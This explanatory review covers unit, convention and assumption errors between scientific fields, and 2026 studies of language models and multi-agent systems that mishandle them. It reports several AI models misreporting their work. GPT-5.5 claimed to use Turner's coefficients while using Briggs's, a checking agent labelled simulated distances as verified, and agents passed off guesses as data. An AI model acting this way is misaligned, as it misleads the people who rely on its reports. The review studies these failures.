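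There is a further complication, because surveyors have several ways of defining a height above sea level. The more refined methods start from a difference in gravitational potential, which is energy per unit of mass and has the dimension L² T⁻². To turn it into metres, surveyors divide by an acceleration due to gravity:

L² T⁻² ÷ L T⁻² = L

The result is correctly a length whichever value of gravity the surveyor uses, but different values produce different heights. The German system uses a theoretical "normal" gravity, while a newer Swiss system uses an approximation of the actual gravity below the point. Official Swiss heights still come from an older system that makes neither correction.

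BKG gives these differences in definition as the main reason the gap between Swiss and German heights varies along the border, from about 32 centimetres near Basel to about 36 near Schaffhausen. A constant that is correct at one crossing is therefore a few centimetres off at another, which might matter for a bridge. The example also shows that conventions and definitions are hard to separate in practice, because an apparent shift of the zero point is partly a difference in how height is defined.

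### How language models handle a change of unit

A language model can usually explain the difference between minutes and seconds, and probably between ellipsoidal heights and heights above sea level, but it may not use this knowledge when a value arrives in an unexpected form. Two experiments from 2026 tested this for units.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models complete school mathematics solutions from the first few steps. Each model received 100 problems twice, once with the normal steps and once with an intermediate result converted to another unit. In a problem about how many hours a man jogs in two weeks, for example, the normal steps reach 240 minutes and the altered steps reach 14,400 seconds.

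The altered value is correct and has its unit written next to it. This makes the experiment fairly similar to a real interface, where a correct value arrives in a different unit from the one the receiving part uses. A model that takes the label into account only has to convert the value.

| Model | Correct with normal steps | Correct after the change of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
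| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |
| Average of all 13 models | 94.8% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025. All three have successors, so the table covers earlier generations of models.

In one of its failures, GPT-4o-mini was asked how many minutes a man needs to wash 64 windows, and the altered steps gave the result as 9,600 seconds. The model correctly recalculated the time as 160 minutes, then converted it back to seconds and answered 9,600. It made no arithmetic mistake and did not mention that the question asked for minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal observe that arithmetic errors often prompted a model to check the earlier steps, but models frequently did not comment on changes of unit.

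Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was less reassuring than its score. In one problem, the altered steps correctly converted 3 hours to 10,800 seconds. The model called this value incorrect, went back to the 3 hours in the question, and reached the right answer by calculating in minutes. A model can start over like this only if it still has the original data. An agent that receives an emissions total from another agent usually can't measure the factory again, so these scores may overstate how well the models would do at an interface between fields.

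The scoring may also have been too strict, because many questions do not name a unit for the answer. If a question only asks how long something will take, 9,600 seconds is as good an answer as 160 minutes, but it would count as wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with the results on units for this reason.

Larger models generally did better, but size helped much less against changes of unit than against errors in arithmetic. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of accuracy that a model kept rose by about 0.07 after a change of unit and by about 0.19 after a wrong calculation. The sizes of the commercial models are guesses, so these figures are rough. GPT-5.2 lost 8 points, while Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 3.

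The paper marks only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini as statistically significant. These marks are hard to interpret, because another model's 35-point drop after wrong arithmetic is unmarked. GPT-5.2 went from 99 correct answers to 91 on the same 100 problems, and a simple paired test puts the probability of such a lopsided change by chance at about 2% at most. With 13 models tested, one such result isn't conclusive, but it would be premature to say that the larger models had no trouble with units.

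### Answers that are wrong by a power of ten

The other experiment is simpler because each question contains the whole problem. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 short word problems and rewrote them, changing the form of the quantities but not their values. A decimal became a fraction, a digit became a word, or 2 metres became 200 centimetres. When the units changed, the question still asked for the answer in the original unit. Atta-Duncan tested five models, all of them free to download and much smaller than the strongest models of 2026.

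Four of the five models answered between 97.1% and 99.9% of the problems correctly after the change of unit. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. One problem required the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres.

Of its 301 wrong answers to the problems with changed units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10 (96 answers), 100 (70) or 1,000 (99). Atta-Duncan considers this consistent with the model counting in the smaller unit and then naming the larger one, though the answers cannot prove what happened inside the model. Nearly all of these errors occurred in two types of problem that involve multiplication. On problems that involved adding two volumes, the model was right 98% of the time.

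The results don't support model size as the explanation. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), of which it uses 6.5 billion at a time. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion in total and answered 99.8% of the same problems correctly. Answer length may be more relevant. With reasoning switched off in both models, the typical answer from Mistral Small 4 was 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 168 for Qwen3.5-4B. Writing out the conversion might have prevented the error, but Atta-Duncan did not test this.

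The answer "3,630 metres" has the right dimension and the unit that the question asked for. A program that checks only the final line would accept it, and someone would find the error only by comparing that line with the working above it. Recording a unit helps only if the unit is correct, and this case falls under wrong units with correct-looking labels in the table on dimensional analysis.

The experiment also contained an interface error. Atta-Duncan's scoring program accepted large numbers in the form common in software (1.494e4) but not in the form common in science (1.494 × 10⁴). The instructions asked the models for "a number" without specifying a form. On problems in scientific notation, the program at first accepted only 0.5% of Mistral Small 4's answers. After Atta-Duncan converted the notation, it accepted 99.6%. Across all five systems, the acceptance rates rose from 0.5–34.7%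 to 88.6–99.6%. A reader who saw only the first figures would have concluded that these models can't handle large numbers.

This error was much easier to find than the one with the boards because the program rejected the answers, whereas it accepted a value from the boards that was wrong by a factor of 100.

One possible way to detect errors is to ask the same question in several units and distrust the answer if the results disagree. Atta-Duncan tried something similar on 120 of the problems, with three forms of each. Among 1,200 sets of answers there were 122 disagreements, and 121 of them were false alarms, in which the answer that the system would have given was right anyway. Three wordings of the question, with the numbers unchanged, led to only 15 disagreements. But the systems made almost no errors on these problems, so there were few to detect, and the method might do better on harder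 material.

### Errors in physics and thermodynamics problems

By contrast, counts of errors in more advanced work give the impression that units hardly matter. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 520 problems, mostly at graduate level, from condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best model, Grok 4, got fewer than 30% right. They then gave GPT-4o the other 17 models' wrong answers, along with the correct answers, and had it sort the errors into eight categories.

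The 17 models made a total of 49 errors of unit or dimension (0 to 6 each), 1,672 errors of mathematics or logic, and 3,763 errors in which they misused a physical concept or model (123 to 325 each). All these models have successors that are probably much better at physics, so the proportions may have changed.

It is tempting to conclude that unit errors are a minor problem and that misunderstood concepts deserve the attention. For single problems in physics this is probably correct. There are several reasons not to extend it to work that combines fields:

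- The scoring program converts units automatically, so a correct answer in an unexpected unit counts as correct. At a real interface, the same answer could cause an error.
- Each problem comes from one field and is complete in itself. No value arrives from another field with another convention.
- GPT-4o sorted the errors, although its own score on these problems was only about 22 out of 100. It had the correct answers to work with, but it may have misjudged the reasons for some failures.
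- The published counts for o3-mini and o4-mini agree in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying error.

The categories also fit interface errors poorly, because none of them covers conventions. The instructions to GPT-4o list sign errors under mathematics, so a model that used the opposite sign convention consistently and correctly would appear to have made a mistake in algebra. Wang and colleagues mention that better handling of "physics conventions" is important for progress, but their counts can't measure how important it is.

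One of their own problems illustrates what such an error would look like. A heavy particle Φ decays into two identical lighter particles φ, and a constant μ describes how strongly they interact. The problem writes the interaction as μΦφφ. A physicist could equally well write ½μΦφφ, so that the ½ cancels a factor of 2 that arises because the two light particles are identical. The rate of decay is proportional to the square of the effective strength:

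with μΦφφ: (2μ)² = 4μ²

with ½μΦφφ: μ²

For the same value of μ, the particle's lifetime is four times longer under the second convention. Putting a value of μ from a paper that uses one convention into a formula that uses the other therefore gives a lifetime that is wrong by a factor of 4, even though the value and the formula are each correct and the dimensions match.

A smaller study, *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025), did count sign errors separately. Experts graded five models, released between 2022 and 2024 and long since superseded, as if they were students in an exam. Each model attempted 22 problems three times each, but the researchers left GPT-3.5 out of the advanced results. The graders assigned each half-point lost to a type of error. Inconsistent signs accounted for 25 of the 402 half-points lost on the simple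 problems and 1 of the 1,192 lost on the advanced ones, while wrong assumptions accounted for 85 and 336 respectively.

Thermodynamics has competing sign conventions. Some textbooks count the work a gas does on its surroundings as positive, while others count the work the surroundings do on the gas as positive. Loubet and colleagues designed their problems to have a single, well-defined solution. One asks for "the work supplied" to the gas, which settles the direction. This is good practice for an exam, but it removes the ambiguity that causes errors between fields. A test of how often models confuse conventions would need at least two correct sources that follow different conventions, and a question that can be answered only by combining them.

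## Assumptions and uncertainty lost between fields

A value can have the right unit, sign and definition and still be wrong for the next step, because it holds only under certain conditions. The specialist who produced it usually knows these conditions, often so well that writing them down seems unnecessary. Somebody then copies the number into a spreadsheet without the conditions, which are recorded only in a methods section or not at all.

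A result may hold only within the range tested. If a toxicologist finds that harm rises in proportion to dose between 1 and 20 milligrams, an economist can't infer from this what happens at 200. It may also hold only for the population studied. People in work are on average healthier than people too ill to work, so a risk estimate from a study of factory workers may be too low for the town around the factory.

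Approximations have conditions too. An epidemiologist may treat the spread of an infection as exponential, which works while almost everybody can still catch it. Suppose that a city of a million people has 100 infections and that the number doubles every week. A hospital planner who simply extends the curve gets these totals:

after 13 weeks: 100 × 2¹³ = 819,200 infections

after 26 weeks: 100 × 2²⁶ ≈ 6.7 billion infections

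Anyone would reject the figure of 6.7 billion. The figure of 819,200 is more dangerous because it is possible, although growth would have slowed well before reaching it as fewer people were left to infect.

In the terms of contract theory, the planner used the epidemiologist's guarantee without the assumption it depended on. The engineers of Ariane 5 made the same mistake when they reused software that could safely handle only the range of numbers a slower rocket produced.

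### Climate modules in economic models

Economists who want to put a price on carbon dioxide need to know how much warming it causes. They can't run a full climate model because it takes too much computing. One popular model takes more than 3,000 processor hours to simulate a single year (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2021, *The climate in climate economics*). Economists therefore build a few simplified climate equations into their own models. The best-known is probably William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy). Its climate module calculates a global temperature from emissions, and a damage function converts the temperature into lost economic output.

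Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2021), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, compared the climate modules in economic models with models from climate science. One test added a single pulse of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and tracked the temperature. In 256 combinations of models from climate science, the temperature rose quickly and then stayed roughly level. In nearly all the economic models, it rose much too slowly. Another test compared how much carbon dioxide the oceans and land absorb each year. Climate science suggests that this amount falls as the gas accumulates in the atmosphere, but in nearly all the economic models it rose.

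The delay affects the price because economists discount future damage, which means that a dollar of damage counts for less the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage of 100 dollars has these values today:

damage after 10 years: 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 74 dollars

damage after 50 years: 100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 23 dollars

At a discount rate of 2%, the early damage is valued at 82 dollars and the late damage at 37 dollars. Lowering the rate to 2% raises the value of the early damage by about 10% and the value of the late damage by about 63%. A model in which warming happens too slowly should therefore produce a price that is too low and too sensitive to the discount rate.

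To measure this effect, Dietz and colleagues kept the economy of DICE unchanged and gave it climate modules that reach the same long-run temperature at different speeds. These are the prices that they presented in July 2020, in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

| Temperature response | Price in 2020 | Price in 2050 | Price in 2100 | Rise in the 2020 price with a lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
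| As fast as in climate science | 27 | 67 | 198 | 50% |
| 5 times slower | 23 | 55 | 159 | 59% |
| 10 times slower | 18 | 42 | 123 | 68% |

The slow versions are artificial, so the table shows only the effect of delay and doesn't measure the error in any published model. Adding the weakening carbon uptake by oceans and land to the fast version raised the price further, from 27 to 30 dollars in 2020 and from 198 to 242 in 2100. When Dietz and colleagues put climate modules from several economic models into DICE and kept the economy the same, the "optimal" warming in 2100 ranged from 2 to 4 °C.

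They conclude that the economic models recommend carbon prices that are too low. But the direction of the error depends on the question. If the aim is to stay below 2 °C at the lowest cost, the original DICE gives a carbon price of 143 dollars in 2020, while DICE with a climate module in line with climate science gives only 48. An analyst who remembered only that DICE prices are "too low" would raise the 143-dollar figure instead of lowering it.

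In reply, Folini and colleagues confirmed that the temperature in the 2016 version of DICE responds too slowly and that its carbon cycle leaves too much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But they found that the equations were adequate and only had the wrong coefficients, so economists could recalibrate the module instead of replacing it. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Dietz and colleagues had already said in 2020 that economists should either replace or recalibrate the temperature equations.

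Surprisingly, recalibration hardly changed the carbon price. Too much carbon dioxide in the air made the model too warm, and a slow response made it too cool, so the two flaws partly cancelled out. However, recalibration made the price much less dependent on the discount rate and lowered long-term warming by about one degree. Someone who checked only the price, with the usual economic settings, would have found little wrong.

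Strictly speaking, the wrong coefficients are an error within the economic model, not at the interface between fields. A climate scientist could have found them with a standard test, but economists don't typically run these tests, according to Folini and colleagues, who also quote an earlier complaint that the climate components had become "opaque to the scientific community". The error probably lasted because the module dealt with climate science but belonged to economists.

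A test version of DICE-2023, the updated form of Nordhaus's model, includes FaIR, a simple climate model from climate science. Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, call its temperature response a large improvement but suspect that its carbon cycle parameters are slightly outdated. A model can include the right equations from another field and still have outdated parameter values.

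The full version of FaIR accounts for the overlap between the radiation that carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide absorb. DICE tracks only carbon dioxide, so when Smith and colleagues connected a newer version of FaIR to it, they switched to a simpler, approximate formula that leaves out the overlap. Someone who knew only the simple formula would have had no reason to recalculate its main constant, but they did so for each of 1,001 versions of the climate model, so that the simple formula continued from where the full one had stopped in 2023.

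### What the average leaves out

Most results are uncertain, and the next field often receives only the central estimate. Suppose that harm grows with the square of exposure, and that exposure has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 (a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean). Someone who knows only the mean calculates

harm = 10² = 100.

The true average harm is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation:

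average harm = 10² + 5² = 125.

If harm is the square of exposure, and exposure is either 5 or 15 with equal probability, then exposure has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Harm is either 25 or 225, so its mean is 125. This is higher than the harm of 100 at the mean exposure, because raising exposure from 10 to 15 adds more harm than lowering it from 10 to 5 removes.

This happens in climate economics, since the damage function in DICE is a constant multiplied by the square of the temperature, as *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) explains. But the effect isn't always large. In relative terms, the mean alone understates the harm by the square of the ratio between standard deviation and mean, as a share of the figure that the mean gives. For the exposure above, this is (5/10)² = 25%. In the "optimal" scenario of Smith and colleagues, warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C, with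 a 5–95% range of 2.4 to 3.6 °C. If the distribution is roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 0.365 °C, and the effect is

(0.365 / 2.9)² ≈ 1.6%.

An economist could reasonably ignore that. If harm rose in proportion to exposure, mean exposure would give the correct average harm. Whether dropping the uncertainty is safe therefore depends on the formula used in the next field, which the person who drops it may never have seen.

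### Errors that move together

Passing on a standard deviation with every value is better, but it may still not be enough. Suppose that somebody adds two values, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both values depend on the same instrument, it is

√(1² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 1) = √3.6 ≈ 1.90.

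The correlation matters most for extreme outcomes. With normally distributed errors, the probability that the sum is more than 3 too high is 1.7% under independence and 5.7% with the correlation. For the difference between the two values, the correct standard deviation is √(1 + 1 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63, so an analyst who assumes independence greatly overstates the uncertainty instead.

A correlation between two values is a property of the pair, so even a complete description of either value doesn't include it. If the values come from different fields, perhaps neither specialist can know about it.

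Smith and colleagues describe how economists often represent uncertainty about the climate by varying only the climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The usual range is about 2 to 5 °C. But it is also uncertain how strongly aerosols, small particles in the air, have cooled the planet. The two uncertainties are linked, because a high sensitivity fits the warming observed so far only if something has masked part of it, such as strong cooling by aerosols or a slow response of the deep ocean.

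Smith and colleagues set the sensitivity to 2, 3 and 5 °C and kept everything else at its middle value. The model reproduced historical temperatures well with 3 °C, but was too cool with 2 °C and substantially too warm with 5 °C. An economist who varies only the sensitivity is therefore calculating damages for climates that the historical record rules out, even though each value is plausible on its own. Folini and colleagues found that changing only the sensitivity gives significantly different carbon prices from recalibrating the whole module.

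### When the standard method no longer applies

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models respect the conditions of a calculation. Both gave the models the whole task at once, within one field or one simulation program, so the failure rates don't measure how often handoffs between fields fail.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces AtmosCoder-Bench, 436 problems from 13 textbooks, mostly on atmospheric science. Models had to write a program for each problem, which counted as solved only if every requested quantity was within 5% of the reference. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, since succeeded by newer models, solved 97.6%, and Qwen-2.5-72B, the weakest model in the main comparison, solved 41.1%.

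Ran and colleagues then made 67 "traps", each by changing one detail of a problem so that the usual method no longer worked. A trap might push an approximation beyond its valid range, or reverse a direction so that the usual sign was wrong. The problem still contained everything needed for the right answer. For each trap, they calculated in advance the answer the usual method would give, which was off by between 13% and 880%. When a model answered wrongly, they could therefore tell whether it had applied the usual method or failed for another reason.

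All nine model configurations failed some traps even though they had solved the original problems. The failure rate on these traps ranged from 36% for the weakest configuration to 3% for the strongest. The traps that pushed an approximation outside its valid range were the hardest, and the models solved only 42% of them. On the clearest of these, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the values that the usual method gives.

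Ran and colleagues conclude that even frontier models remain weak at recognising when a familiar method is invalid. The 3% seems rather small to support that conclusion, but it is probably an underestimate. GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and a trap entered the set only if a frontier model could solve it, which excluded any trap that defeats every model.

The most instructive case from Ran and colleagues is a textbook problem about how pollution from a factory spreads on a completely overcast night. The problem specifies a set of coefficients associated with Turner. GPT-5.5 with reasoning used a different set, by Briggs, but claimed to have used Turner's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the air as stable because it was night, but clouds slow the cooling of the ground, so the correct class was neutral. Only 2 of 48 runs gave the right answer. Ran and colleagues treat this case as an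 illustration and exclude it from their statistics on the models' limits.

The false claim about Turner's coefficients would be particularly harmful at a handoff between fields. A health researcher who needed a concentration based on Turner's coefficients would see that the label matched and continue. Checking the label against what the receiving field needs protects that field only if the label is true, and here only someone who read the program could have known it was false.

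Asking several models might not help either. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have selected it.

The traps were also easier than many real handoffs in one respect, because the text always included the decisive condition. A model that receives "819,200 infections" from another field, without being told that the figure assumes exponential growth, would have to detect that an assumption is missing. Models are probably less reliable at this than at applying a stated condition, but AtmosCoder-Bench did not test it.

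### Simulations that run with the wrong physics

A program can also contain an assumption that nobody intended. Suppose that an engineer wants to know how a metal part heats up over ten minutes. The equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = q,

where T is the temperature, ρ the density, c the heat capacity, k the conductivity and q the heat supplied. The first term describes how the temperature changes over time, and the second how heat spreads through the metal. If the first term is missing, the program solves

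−∇·(k∇T) = q,

which gives the temperatures after everything has settled. That is a perfectly good equation for a part that has been heating all day. The simulation runs without an error and produces a plausible map of temperatures, but they are the wrong ones for ten minutes.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested how often language models write such simulations. They chose MOOSE, a widely used program for simulating physical processes such as heat flow and mechanical stress. MOOSE users write an input file made up of blocks, each of which adds a known term to the equations. Song and colleagues compiled a table that assigns a type of term to each block. Their software uses this table, rather than a language model, to rebuild the equations, boundary conditions, starting conditions and treatment of time from the input file.

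The software then compares the rebuilt equations with a reference and calculates a score:

score = 1 − (total weight of failed checks ÷ total weight of all checks)

The test set has 220 tasks from seven areas of physics, each with an expert-written reference. An error in the structure of the equations counts more than a wrong parameter. The models could correct their files using either MOOSE's error messages or a list of mismatches in the equations.

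| Model | Feedback | File runs | Runs, score of at least 0.85 | Runs, score below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

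The percentages refer to all 220 tasks. With error messages alone, about half of the files that ran had the wrong physics by this measure, so a successful run is very weak evidence that a file solves the right problem.

However, a file can count as "wrong physics" by scoring below 0.85 because of a wrong boundary or starting condition, even if its main equation is right. To count as running, a file only had to produce no error within two seconds. The score can also miss errors, because it doesn't account for some wrong material values or measure the accuracy of the numerical solution. The 40% is best read as the share of files that a user might accept although they differ noticeably from the task.

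Many of these simulations combine several physical processes, so they are closer to interdisciplinary work than a textbook problem is. But a single model writes each file from a single description, so no values are passed between specialists. The method also depends on a language in which every block has a fixed mathematical meaning. Song and colleagues tried it on four other simulation languages, but only as a proof of concept. The method has no obvious equivalent for sentences in a draft paper.

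The feedback on equations is also limited in actual use, where no expert reference exists and the software compares the file with the model's own summary of the task. If the model reads "insulated wall" as a wall at a fixed temperature, both the summary and the file will contain the mistake, and the software will report a match. Such misreadings are probably more common when the description comes from another field.

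## How AI systems pass errors between steps, agents and tools

Most of the experiments above gave a model one complete problem. In longer work, values pass between parts, and errors can enter in three ways. A single model that writes every part may guess an unstated convention. An agent may send a value to another agent as text, and the receiver may accept it without checking. A database may return data that is incomplete, converted or missing its unit, and still report success.

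### Guessing an unstated convention

Suppose an emissions file gives only "10 tonnes", and a user asks an agent for the cost at 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists several possible responses to such a gap. The agent could ask what the tonnes refer to and wait, calculate a cost and ask at the same time, or calculate a cost and state that it has assumed carbon dioxide. It could also write "10 tonnes of carbon dioxide" as if the file contained those words, which is the dangerous response because the reader can't tell the guess from the data.

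*AM-Bench* (2026) measured what agents do when part of their instructions is missing or ambiguous. When agents lacked a clear goal, their task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some stopped to ask. When they lacked a clear constraint, their completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the constraint was missing altogether, every completed run failed the constraint checks.

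The last result is less damning than it sounds, because an agent can hardly obey a rule it wasn't given unless it asks or finds the rule somewhere. The contrast with missing goals is more informative, because a missing goal often stops the work and somebody notices, while a missing constraint does not. A missing convention is more like a missing constraint, since an agent can multiply 10 by 100 and get 1,000 without knowing what the tonnes consist of.

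An AI system may also notice that information is missing and continue without it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of a task with "xxxx" and left the record of earlier actions in place. Some models acknowledged that the task information was missing but carried on anyway.

*LHAW* (2026) argues that current agents lack robust ways to recognise missing information, but it also points out that they can sometimes infer it by exploring their files. An agent that opens the scientist's notes might find "tonnes of carbon" there. If the agent guesses wrongly instead, it will probably use the same guess in the table, the text and the conclusion, so someone who checks the draft for consistency will not find the error.

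### Treating another agent's value as settled

Elina argues that agents may treat a wrong value from an earlier agent as authoritative and build increasingly coherent work around it. There is some evidence for this. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a study in which agents acted on claims in a file or log without checking current evidence.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), who developed AgentAsk, give the most detailed account of errors in the messages between agents. They audited 824 execution logs, and several annotators sorted the errors into four kinds. The annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

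| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the logs | Settled by one question in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message omits a detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | The agents use the same name for different things, or different names for one thing | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong value or a malformed structure | 36.8% | 75.4% |
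| Capability gap | The task has gone to an agent that is unsuited to it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a handoff fails. The mix of errors also depends on the tasks. In the later tests, data gaps were the most common kind of error (36.8%), ahead of signal corruption (30.9%).

The carbon example is a data gap if the message contains only "10 tonnes", and referential drift if one agent writes "emissions" to mean carbon and the other reads it as carbon dioxide. Every value in the message can be correct in both kinds of error. Up to 56% of the logged errors could therefore be interface errors in the strict sense, though the audit doesn't establish how many were. Signal corruption mostly covers ordinary errors that one agent makes and passes to another.

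AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message before the receiver uses it. It decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. Lin and colleagues trained it on examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good behaviour. The program rewarded a question if no further question was necessary, and penalised frequent questions. The last column of the table uses the same criterion, so "settled" means that AgentAsk judged no further question necessary, and the value may still be wrong.

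Lin and colleagues then added AgentAsk to four multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.29 to 3.45 points, from about 78–80% to about 82–83%. They rose by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5 asked the questions instead.

The paper's abstract credits AgentAsk with gains of up to 4.69% at an extra cost below 10%, but the 4.69 belongs to GPT-5, which was much more expensive. These are the results for one system on school mathematics:

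| Who asks | Accuracy | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.26% | – | – |
| AgentAsk | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.10% | 29% | 34% |

Clearer messages may explain only part of the gain. A question such as "Are you sure about the second step?" also prompts an agent to redo its work, and a strong agent can give away part of the solution in its question. None of the tasks required an agent to combine the conventions of two fields, so the effect on interdisciplinary work could be larger or smaller.

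Asking a question helps only if somebody acts on the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each failure. These errors typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued unchanged. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

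Most of these failures began with a wrong decision (40 runs) or a fabrication (25 runs), so they are mainly ordinary errors that later agents accepted. Ten were closer to interface errors, because the agent managing a group passed on a garbled or different task, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

Wang and colleagues' results are uncertain because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and they did not check its labels against human ones. They also looked only at failed runs, which excludes every run in which an agent used the evidence in time to avoid failure.

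### Tools that report success

Agents also get data from scientific databases. ToolUniverse is a platform that connects language models to many of them. The agent sends its request to a wrapper, a small program that passes it to the database's API, the interface that other programs use. The response returns the same way, and information can disappear at any point.

In September 2026, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, published an audit of this chain. They define a silent failure by three conditions:

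- The call to the tool appears successful.
- The returned information is incomplete, transformed, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
- Nothing adequately informs the user or the agent of the limitation.

The researchers drew a random sample of 63 databases and other resources, and had a language model search the documentation for possible failures and test them. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 resources with 104 wrappers. They confirmed 91 failures, or 46% of the cases. In seven of the 15 resources, more than half of the cases failed. The highest failure rate was 75%, for Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity.

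The test cases targeted suspected failures, so the 46% failure rate does not show how often ToolUniverse fails in general. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as typical. They also write in one place that they chose the 15 resources at random and in another that they picked those with documented candidate failures.

The location of the failures is probably more informative. The API accounted for 52 and the wrapper for 25, often because it offered only part of what the database's website offers. Of the remaining 14, three had no clear location, and the rest arose in the database itself or when the agent misread a usable response. The agent ran on a light model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A stronger model might misread fewer responses, but it could not read fields missing from them.

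Some failures cut off part of the data. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but the search returns at most 1,000. An agent that counts the results of a broad search may therefore report 1,000 when the true number is many times higher.

Others involved conversions. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, stores the chemically modified protein phospho-SMAD3 simply as SMAD3, so a biologist can no longer tell which form an experiment measured. It also gives statistical significance as a score calculated from a value q, where a smaller q means stronger evidence:

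score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

A score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent read it as a raw count of 500. Even an agent that recognised the score as a measure of significance could wrongly treat 60 as twice as strong as 30, although q is a thousand times smaller at 60.

Missing units were a problem in Expression Atlas, where gene activity arrived without a statement of whether it was in FPKM or TPM. Both units adjust the amount of genetic material detected for the length of the gene, but TPM also scales each sample so that its values add up to one million. The conversion is

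TPM = FPKM × 1,000,000 ÷ (sum of all FPKM values in the sample).

If the FPKM values in a sample sum to 400,000 (an invented figure), 20 FPKM equals 50 TPM. Unlike the factor of 44/12 that converts carbon to carbon dioxide, this factor changes from sample to sample. An analyst who learns of the mistake later can't correct it without the sample's other values.

The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as results that a wrapper may have cut short. Singh and colleagues report this as a qualitative observation, without a rate.

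The software that runs the agents can hide a failure too. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that directed the others in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. They found this with a simple text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

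### Why errors are not independent

A simple calculation shows why long chains are risky. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 98% each,

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so almost one run in five contains an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

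H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With s = 50%, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this the textbook picture and discusses where it fails. Elina also uses the formula, but warns that assuming independence is unrealistic because later agents reuse earlier agents' results.

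The true success rate can be higher than 82% when one error causes others. If the system misreads a definition at the start of 2% of runs and gets all ten steps wrong, and every other run is perfect, each step is still right 98% of the time, but 98% of runs are entirely correct. The failed runs are worse, though, because all ten steps agree with each other, which looks like confirmation. If the errors were independent, about nine in ten failed runs would contain only one wrong step, and the steps around it might contradict it.

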